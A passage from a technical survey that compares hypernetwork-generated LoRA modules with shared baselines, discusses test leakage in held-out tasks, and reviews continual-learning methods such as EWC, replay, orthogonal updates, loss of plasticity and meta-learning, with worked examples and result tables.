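Text-to-LoRA gained 10.6 points over the plain parent, but the single shared module gained 9.6. Most of the one-point difference comes from two coding benchmarks, and a significance test found no reliable difference between Text-to-LoRA, Zhyper and the shared module. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a similar result from the original experiments, with 67.7% for Text-to-LoRA and 66.3% for the shared module. Neither comparison included the shared module with worked examples in its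 prompt, which would have been a stronger baseline.

The averages hide a large shortfall on some tasks. On HellaSwag, Text-to-LoRA scored 64.9%, against 87.9% for a module trained on HellaSwag itself.

At each place in the model, Zhyper uses one A and one B for all tasks, and its hypernetwork generates only eight numbers, which scale the eight components of their product. Like FLUTE, it combines a large shared part with a very small part for each task. It scored half a point lower than Text-to-LoRA with a twenty-sixth of the parameters, so these benchmarks seem to need little adjustment between tasks.

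Generated modules look more useful when tasks need different answers to similar questions. Abdalla and colleagues trained Zhyper on Reddit answers from various countries' forums, then tested it on questions about the customs of countries absent from training. It scored 67.8% on a multiple-choice version and 36.3% on a harder true-or-false version, while a single module trained on all the countries scored 64.9% and 29.1%. But Text-to-LoRA did no better than the shared module on the multiple-choice version, scoring 63.6%. When whole regions were held out instead, the shared module also beat Zhyper on the multiple-choice questions about Oceania. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) similarly reports that its hypernetwork beat the alternatives in a larger share of domains as the tasks became more diverse.

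### What happens further from the training tasks

In their conference poster, Charakorn and colleagues report that Text-to-LoRA did better on unseen benchmarks as they added training tasks, and worse when the description didn't fit the task. The Decoder reports that scores also depended on how close a new task was to the training tasks.

*LoRAGen* shows how steep the drop can be. The table gives average accuracy on the same six tasks, first when the training library contained a module for each task, then when it didn't. The parent model is FLAN-T5-Large.

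| | Task in the library | Task left out |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Text-to-LoRA, trained by copying modules | 88.4 | 35.2 |
| LoRAGen | 95.8 | 40.2 |
| Module trained on the task itself | 96.0 | – |

Without the task in their libraries, Text-to-LoRA gained half a point over the parent and LoRAGen gained 5.5 points, whereas a module trained on the task would add 61. Training Text-to-LoRA on the tasks' answers would probably have improved its result here. The high scores in the first column are weak evidence that the methods generate modules well, because a plain average of trained modules reached 95.6% on the same tasks.

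Later work has mostly moved from describing tasks to storing information. *vSFT* (2026) lists hypernetworks that generate modules from documents, code repositories and written skills for AI agents, and it uses one to update an agent's weights from a supervisor's comments. *SHINE* (2026) argues that some earlier designs are restricted to simple tasks because they reuse one small network for every layer. Storing a document in a module is a different problem from teaching a model an unfamiliar task, so success at storing documents is little evidence of success at teaching new tasks.

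### When a held-out task is not really new

A task left out of fine-tuning is not always new to the model. The pretraining data may contain the test questions or their answers, and the fine-tuning data may include a very similar task. Both kinds of leakage make a model seem better at new tasks than it is.

In Braccaioli and colleagues' results, tasks drawn from ImageNet gave 94.9% accuracy on large animals, 24 points more than GEOM's training on other domains, because ImageNet contains many of the same animals. Leaving out a domain didn't remove all the leakage from GEOM, because its frozen feature network had already been trained on ImageNet, including many of the "unseen" animals. The researchers replaced this network with CLIP and found a broadly similar pattern, but CLIP was trained on a huge collection of images and captions, which probably included animals too. The comparison between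 separate and merged datasets is more reliable, because both versions used the same feature network.

Text-to-LoRA's test benchmarks include GSM8K, but its training tasks include other mathematical word problems, as the example in *LoRA Adapters On Tap* shows. Its developers held out 11 tasks and removed 10 more datasets that could have contaminated the benchmarks. This protects against training on the test data, but school mathematics was still not a new kind of task for Text-to-LoRA. LoRAGen's six test tasks come from the FLAN collection, which the developers of its parent model, FLAN-T5, had used for instruction tuning, so the tasks were new to the generator but probably not to the parent.

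| Design | Leakage it prevents | Leakage that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove datasets that overlap with the benchmarks (Text-to-LoRA) | Training on the test data | Similar training tasks; contact in pretraining |
| Leave out every task of the tested kind (FLAN, T0) or a whole domain (GEOM) | Close relatives in the training data | Contact in pretraining |
| Test on invented facts, or on events after the parent's pretraining | Contact in pretraining | Similar training tasks |

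Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent only partly controls for test data that appeared in pretraining. The parent's score already includes some of the benefit of that data, but fine-tuning may also teach the model to produce memorised answers that it previously couldn't express in the right format, which would look like a gain on a new task. A module trained on the same data as the method under test is a better baseline because it would benefit in the same way.

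Shenfeld and colleagues used questions about natural disasters of 2025, and Chen and colleagues used invented families, so new test material is practical to make. None of the many-task studies described here both tests on such material and leaves every related kind of task out of training. Their scores therefore probably overstate how well these models would do on a task whose kind and material were both new.

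## Do continual-learning methods help on tasks not yet seen?

In continual learning, tasks arrive one after another instead of being available to train on together, and the model should stay good at the old tasks while it learns new ones. Most studies therefore test methods only on tasks the model has already trained on. The few that also test untrained tasks suggest that preventing forgetting mostly preserves what the parent model could already do. Scores above the parent's are less common, and ordinary fine-tuning on one task after another is sometimes as good as any special method at producing them.

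### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects an old task without storing any of its data. When training on the old task ends, the developer records the weights θ_old and estimates an importance F for each weight. Training on the next task then minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F(θ − θ_old)²

where the sum runs over all the weights and λ sets the strength of the protection. F is the average squared slope of the old answers' log-probability with respect to that weight. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, stiff where F is large and loose where F is small.

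The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. In Bayesian continual learning, as Adel describes it, what the old data imply about the weights becomes the starting assumption for the new data. In logarithms,

log P(θ | all data) = log P(new data | θ) + log P(θ | old data) + constant

For a neural network, the distribution P(θ | old data) is too complicated to store. EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on θ_old that is narrow in the directions where F is large. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which gives the penalty with λ = 1.

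Suppose a model has two weights, whose importances F to the old task are 10 and 0.1. The old task is best at (0, 0) and the new one at (1, 1). The new task's loss is ½Σ(θ − 1)², which equals 1 before training on it begins. Adding the penalty ½λΣFθ² for moving away from the old optimum gives a total that is lowest when each weight is θ = 1/(1 + λF).

| λ | First weight | Second weight | Old task's loss | New task's loss |
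|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no protection) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

With λ = 1, EWC barely changes the first weight but lets the second move most of the way to its optimum for the new task. The old task's loss is 0.08 instead of 5.05, but the new task still has a loss of 0.42, nearly all of it from the first weight. Protecting the old task limits learning on the new one, and λ only determines by how much.

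EWC can also limit learning on the new task without protecting the old one, because it treats each weight separately. Suppose the old task depends only on the sum of two weights, with loss ½(θ₁ + θ₂)², and the new task is best at (1, −1). Moving there from (0, 0) would not hurt the old task, because the sum stays zero. But EWC gives each weight an importance of 1, so with λ = 1 it stops halfway, at (0.5, −0.5).

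The penalty also gives little protection when the model has learned the old task very well, unless λ is very large. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the slope with respect to that token's logit is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001, so F is tiny for every weight.

### Replay

Replay keeps some examples from each old task and mixes them into the training batches for the new one. In the example with importances 10 and 0.1, it finds the same solution as EWC with λ = 1, because the old loss is exactly quadratic. In the example where only the sum matters, replay does better than EWC, because training on the real old loss together with the new one leads directly to (1, −1), which is perfect for both tasks.

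Replay requires keeping old data, which privacy rules may forbid. A small sample may represent the old task badly, and a large one adds computation to every later task. When two tasks need different values of the same weight, replay can only find a compromise, as EWC does.

### Updates in unused directions

Other methods let the model change only in directions that earlier tasks do not use. When a layer computes Wu, a training step on a new input u_new changes W by −ηg u_newᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the error signal at the layer's output. The layer's output for an old input u_old therefore shifts by

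−ηg (u_new · u_old)

If the two inputs are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the old output does not change. Orthogonal-gradient methods store the main directions that old tasks used and remove those directions from every new update.

Suppose all the old inputs point along (1, 0) and the new input is (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary step changes the old output 0.6 times as much as the new one. Projection keeps only the part of the update along (0, 0.8), so the old output doesn't change and the new one changes 0.64 times as much as in an ordinary step. If the new input is (0.98, 0.2), the new output changes only 0.04 times as much, so learning takes about 25 times as many steps. If the new input is (1, 0), the layer can't learn the new task at all.

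These methods therefore fail when tasks are similar, which is just when one task could help another. They also run out of room. Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation*, describe a common version that reserves enough directions to cover 95% of each task's gradient, so every task leaves fewer for the next. (PackNet has the same problem with weights.)

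O-LoRA applies the idea to LoRA modules. Each task gets a new module, the old ones stay frozen, and training keeps the new module's low-rank subspace orthogonal to the earlier ones. The model adds up all the modules for every input, so it doesn't need task labels at inference. But orthogonal modules can still interfere with each other. If the old module responds to the direction (1, 0) and the new one to (0, 1), an input from the old task such as (0.9, 0.4) still activates the new module at 0.4 of its strength.

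### How well the methods protect old tasks

Much of the work on language models uses three benchmarks. TRACE has eight very different tasks, usually in the order that *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) lists: C-STANCE (attitudes in Chinese text), FOMC (central-bank statements), MeetingBank (meeting summaries), Py150 (Python code), ScienceQA, two arithmetic tasks from NumGLUE, and 20Minuten (German news). Each task has 5,000 training examples. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the other two benchmarks, SuperNI and Long Sequence. SuperNI has 15 tasks, three each from dialogue, information extraction, question answering, summarising and sentiment. Long Sequence has 15 classification tasks.

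Replay doesn't stop forgetting when the stored sample is small. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), three instruction-tuned models trained on the TRACE tasks in sequence, with 1% of each earlier task's data mixed in, still lost 3.4 to 5.4 points on earlier tasks. In *Recurrent Knowledge Identification and Fusion for Language Model Continual Learning* (2025), storing 50% of each task's data instead of 2% raised one model's final score from 71.2 to 76.1.

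O-LoRA struggles when the tasks are varied. On SuperNI, *Recurrent Knowledge Identification and Fusion* reports these results for T5-large, an older language model:

| Method | Final score | Change on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 25.9 | −24.6 |
| Replay | 35.4 | −15.8 |
| Recurrent-KIF (the paper's own method) | 43.3 | −8.4 |
| Training on all tasks together | 50.7 | – |

Newer models have the same difficulty. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) compares methods on Qwen3-8B and two Llama models. O-LoRA forgot less than a single LoRA module trained on each task in turn, but every method forgot more on SuperNI than on the easier benchmarks.

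A model that forgets less is not necessarily more accurate. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but had lower average accuracy (59.5% vs. 64.5%).

### Does less forgetting bring more forward transfer?

Few papers report a model's score on tasks before it trains on them, and fewer compare that score with the parent model's. We can get both from the results of Gu and colleagues, who fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on two sequences of tasks. The UCIT sequence is ImageNet-R (recognising drawings and other renditions), ArxivQA (scientific figures), VizWiz (captions for photographs), IconQA, CLEVR (arithmetic about scenes) and Flickr30k (captions). The MLLM-DCL sequence covers remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance.

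The table shows the average change on old tasks and the average accuracy on tasks the model had not yet reached. The parent's figure is its average accuracy on the same later tasks.

| Method | UCIT: old tasks | UCIT: tasks not yet trained | MLLM-DCL: old tasks | MLLM-DCL: tasks not yet trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | – | 34.8 | – | 35.5 |
| LoRA, task after task | −15.4 | 26.8 | −11.2 | 32.4 |
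| O-LoRA | −11.1 | 27.0 | −9.7 | 33.3 |
| KeepLoRA (also uses orthogonal updates) | −7.9 | 28.4 | −2.1 | 33.7 |
| EBLoRA (Gu's method) | −2.0 | 34.6 | −0.7 | 34.4 |

Methods that forgot less also did better on later tasks, but none beat the parent model. On UCIT, plain LoRA lost 8 points on tasks it had never trained on, while EBLoRA lost almost nothing. Gu and colleagues call the score on later tasks forward transfer, but here it measures how much of the parent's ability a method retains, and they treat the parent's score as the upper bound.

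Reduced forgetting is also only loosely linked to accuracy on later tasks. On UCIT, KeepLoRA halved the forgetting of plain LoRA but gained only 1.6 points on later tasks. EBLoRA's advantage comes from giving all directions of the update equal strength, whereas an ordinary LoRA update puts most of its strength into a few. That change alone raised accuracy on later tasks from 26.8% to 34.3%. Adding orthogonal updates cut forgetting from 5.1 points to 2.6 but left accuracy on later tasks slightly lower, at 34.0%. The gain from equalizing strength fits Palit and colleagues' finding that removing the largest single component of an update brought back hidden facts.

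The averages obscure one case of transfer. In the version of EBLoRA without orthogonal updates, accuracy on Flickr30k was 37.6% after the first two tasks, below the parent's 41.9%. Training on VizWiz, another captioning task, then raised it to 52.3%, about ten points above the parent.

Liu and colleagues, whose two definitions of forward transfer gave very different values for EWC, ran a text-only test. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 examples from each of six tasks, in the order tweet anger, emotion, news topics, entailment, one-sentence summaries and headlines. The last column shows the average score on each next task, before training on it, minus the parent model's score.

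| Method | Final average | Forgetting | Next task, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, task after task | 55.2 | 3.4 | +1.7 |
| EWC | 55.4 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Replay | 55.6 | 1.7 | +0.4 |
| Several modules and a router | 53.4 | 4.8 | +0.5 |
| LoRA with smoothing | 55.9 | 2.7 | +2.7 |
| AdvCL (Liu's full method) | 56.6 | 1.5 | +2.4 |

Replay halved forgetting, but the gain on the next task shrank. EWC improved neither. Smoothing, which trains the model on inputs with small, deliberately harmful changes to their embeddings, raised transfer (the last column) for plain LoRA, replay and EWC, but not for the router. Across all 20 variants that Liu and colleagues trained in sequence, the correlation between forgetting and transfer is about −0.3, so less forgetting was only weakly associated with more transfer. Each task had only 200 test examples, so differences of about a point could easily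 be chance.

### Robots that hardly forgot

Robot control offers a test on tasks that never enter the sequence at all. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and output movements. They used reinforcement learning with LoRA on one manipulation task after another. These are success rates on the held-out tasks in three benchmarks, in per cent:

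| Method | Spatial | Object | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 51.5 | 19.6 | 83.4 |
| LoRA, task after task | 57.1 | 25.4 | 86.6 |
| EWC | 52.6 | 25.3 | 86.5 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 49.2 | 26.7 | 83.2 |
| All tasks together | 51.2 | 27.6 | 85.2 |

Here fine-tuning did improve on the parent, by 3 to 6 points with plain sequential training. There was too little forgetting to explain most of the differences between methods. On old spatial tasks, plain sequential training lost 0.3 points, EWC 0.7 and replay 0.6. EWC held back new learning, raising success on the training spatial tasks by 9 points, compared with 24 for plain sequential training. Replay learned nearly as much as plain sequential training on those tasks but still ended below the parent on held-out spatial tasks.

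Hu and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to the combination of a large pretrained model, LoRA, and training on the model's own attempts. Removing any one of them increased forgetting significantly. This is consistent with the evidence that on-policy training keeps a model close to its parent. The result may therefore not carry over to supervised fine-tuning, where the answers come from outside the model. The held-out tasks, like the training tasks, are manipulation tasks.

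### Gains nearby and losses elsewhere

Transfer to an unseen domain depends on how close it is to the domains the model has trained on. *TFGN* (2026) continues pretraining a language model on one domain after another, keeping each domain's updates orthogonal to the earlier ones. Training on Python made the model better at predicting JavaScript and mathematical text before it had trained on either, but it improved little or not at all on biomedical text and Chinese. The model still uses all its weights for every input, so orthogonal updates don't stop a new domain from benefiting from an old one. In *JumpLoRA* (2026), making LoRA updates sparse improved both backward and forward transfer.

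A model can also score well on the tasks it was trained on while getting worse at others. In *LLaVA-c* (2025), O-LoRA was among the best methods on five new image tasks, but the model lost its original ability to follow instructions. *GeRe* (2025) tracks MMLU, the broad knowledge test, while a model learns 15 tasks. In one run, the average on the learned tasks rose from 64.0 to 70.5 over the first nine tasks, while MMLU fell from 64.7 to 60.2.

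Less forgetting has therefore come with better scores on untrained tasks mainly where fine-tuning did damage, as in LLaVA. Where it did little damage, as in the robots and Liu's six tasks, EWC and replay made little difference or made results worse. There is no strong reason to expect more from EWC or orthogonal updates, since both work by limiting how the model's weights change, and a gain over the parent model requires useful changes.

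### Can old tasks help a model learn a new one?

Old tasks might still help once training on the new one begins. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, with only 50 training examples per task. Scores before training are uninformative because the parent model scores zero under their strict answer format. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on only the 50 examples from one TRACE task, then on an even mix of those examples and data from one other TRACE task, for all 56 ordered pairs of tasks.

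Most mixtures of data from two tasks lowered the loss on the target task, but ten raised it. The largest improvement was 0.88, when data from one NumGLUE arithmetic task was added to training on the other. The loss on ScienceQA rose with data from four of the seven other tasks, and rose most with German news. Replaying old data indiscriminately can therefore slow learning on a new task.

Continual-learning methods can help on a new task only if there is room to improve on it. On a common suite of 15 classification tasks, ten times as much training data raised a small model's accuracy by only 0.02 on average, so no method could have shown much transfer there. TRACE left more room for improvement, but the gain from the best helper shrank as Meng and colleagues moved to larger Qwen models. At 7 billion parameters, the gain was zero even when they chose the helper after seeing the results.

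The benefit of a helpful task can also disappear during training. Starting from a LoRA module trained on the helpful task gave an early advantage, but further training erased it. Mixing the helpful task's data into every batch preserved the advantage.

Their method, Transfer-Selective Replay, chooses which old data to replay. Before training on a new task, it computes the direction in which that task would first change a fresh LoRA module, and compares this with the stored directions of the old tasks. The comparison identified the best helper for four of the eight TRACE tasks. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those of saved earlier versions. These are accuracies on the TRACE sequence, in per cent:

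| Model | Method | Just after learning each task | At the end of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | LoRA, task after task | 39.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Transfer-Selective Replay | 43.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, task after task | 66.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Transfer-Selective Replay | 67.0 | 68.4 |

Final scores rose by 21 and 10 points, but scores just after learning each task rose by only 4 and 1. Most of the gain came from better retention, particularly in the larger model.

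Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, define "forward transfer" differently, as the score just after training on a task minus the score just before. A model that could already do the task therefore has low forward transfer. They compared it with backward transfer in ten language models. When scores were based on each model's own predictions, the correlation between the two averaged −0.13, and its sign varied across models. When scores were based on how well the internal features separate the classes, the correlation averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model and measure. Models whose features changed less on old tasks also gained less from new ones.

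Part of that relation may come from how the two measures are calculated. The score just after training is added in forward transfer and subtracted in backward transfer, so any error in it moves them in opposite directions. Still, the result is what we would expect from the EWC example, and it shows that a single number for forgetting can mislead. Retraining only the output layer closed 96% to 99% of the gap to joint training for methods that used replay or distillation, and about three-quarters of it for plain sequential training.

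### Loss of plasticity

A network that trains for a very long time can lose the ability to learn anything new, whether or not it remembers its old tasks. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, whose main paper on this appeared in 2024, turned image datasets into long sequences of tasks. Each task in one sequence was to tell apart a new pair of ImageNet classes. In a 2023 version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. In their experiments with altered handwritten digits, the decline began sooner in smaller networks.

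One likely cause is that some units come to output zero for every input. In many networks, such a unit receives no gradient, so training can't bring it back. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes. Every so often it gives a few of the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Because the outgoing weights are zero, the reset doesn't disturb the network's current answers, just as adding a LoRA module doesn't at first because its B matrix starts at zero. The reset units can then learn, and networks trained this way kept their ability to learn through the whole sequence. Penalising large weights also helped.

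The effect occurs in language models too. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* describes GPT-style models trained on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, recorded how fast its loss fell, and discarded it. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters began learning Vietnamese more slowly after the first cycle, and the one with 83 million after the seventh. The larger models first became better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5% in the largest, before getting worse.

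The researchers fitted a formula for the number T of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins in a model with P parameters:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Doubling the model's size therefore lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before it declines. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, though both are far larger than any model in the experiment. Three small models also declined when all eight languages were mixed, so the decline can occur without changing tasks.

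Inactive units explain only part of this. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the number of inactive units did not increase after the fifth cycle, and the model still kept getting worse. Resetting inactive units may therefore not be enough for language models, though the researchers didn't test it. They suggest several other possible remedies, including stronger weight decay, which *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found to help.

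For fine-tuning, the best evidence comes from models that were pretrained for too long. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion-token version before fine-tuning but worse after it, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% on a test of science questions. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such drop at up to 3 trillion tokens. The formula's predictions agree with the results for both sizes.

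Springer and colleagues' explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile, so that a change of the same size does more damage. Adding equal amounts of random noise to the weights of small models hurt the longest-trained ones most. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining didn't lower the score on that task, but it did lower scores on some other tests. This is not quite loss of plasticity, because the model could still learn the new task, though it forgot more in the process.

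There was no comparable decline over a series of fine-tuning tasks in the studies above, but they used at most 15 tasks. Dohare's used thousands. In Liu and colleagues' six-task sequence, every method without smoothing left the model slightly better at learning the next task, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, than a fresh copy of the parent trained on that task alone. If repeated fine-tuning does make large pretrained models worse at learning new tasks, sequences this short are unlikely to reveal it.

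### Meta-learning how to learn in sequence

EWC, replay and orthogonal updates all protect a network that nobody prepared for learning in sequence. Meta-learning can prepare it, by making sequential learning itself the training task. Khurram Javed and Martha White proposed this in 2019 in a method called online-aware meta-learning (OML). It splits the network into early layers, which turn an input into features, and later layers, which turn the features into an answer:

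1. Choose a few classes and show the network their examples one class at a time. After each example, take one gradient step on the later layers only.
2. Test the resulting network on examples from those classes and from other classes in the meta-training data.
3. Change the early layers and the starting weights of the later layers to lower that test error, taking the whole series of inner steps into account.

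MAML's outer loop scores a model only on the task it has just adapted to, while OML's also scores how much adapting hurt performance on everything else, so features that cause interference raise the loss. In the formula for orthogonal updates, a step on a new input changes the output on an old one in proportion to u_new · u_old. This suggests learning features that rarely overlap between classes, which keeps that product small, and OML can do this. The early layers then stay frozen while the network learns new classes.

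In 2020 Shawn Beaulieu and colleagues introduced ANML, which adds a second network that multiplies each of the first network's features by a number between 0 and 1, depending on the input. When that number is near zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to the answer, and the weights applied to it receive almost no gradient, so training on that input barely changes them. ANML learned up to 600 classes in sequence, over more than 9,000 training steps.

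Both methods are tested on unseen tasks, which use handwritten characters that were not in the meta-training data. These characters come from the same dataset, Omniglot, so the test covers new classes but not a new kind of task.

*Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures*, a later thesis, describes a network that learns new characters without gradient steps. The network receives each image together with the previous image's label, and learns by updating memory cells in its layers while its weights stay fixed, much as a prompted language model learns from worked examples. It beat OML and ANML on Omniglot sequences of every length tested. In a series of 20 tasks, its advantage over the first 19 was small, with an average accuracy of 93.2% compared with 91.8% for ANML. ANML's accuracy on the last task was only about 56%, which the thesis attributes to a problem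 with momentum in its training.

These methods would be much harder to use on a language model. The outer loop must track the effect of every inner step, so it needs more computation as the sequence gets longer. A fine-tuning run has thousands of steps, and a language model has far more weights than an Omniglot classifier. The features learned in meta-training also suit sequences like the ones used there, and a different kind of task may need features that the frozen early layers don't compute.
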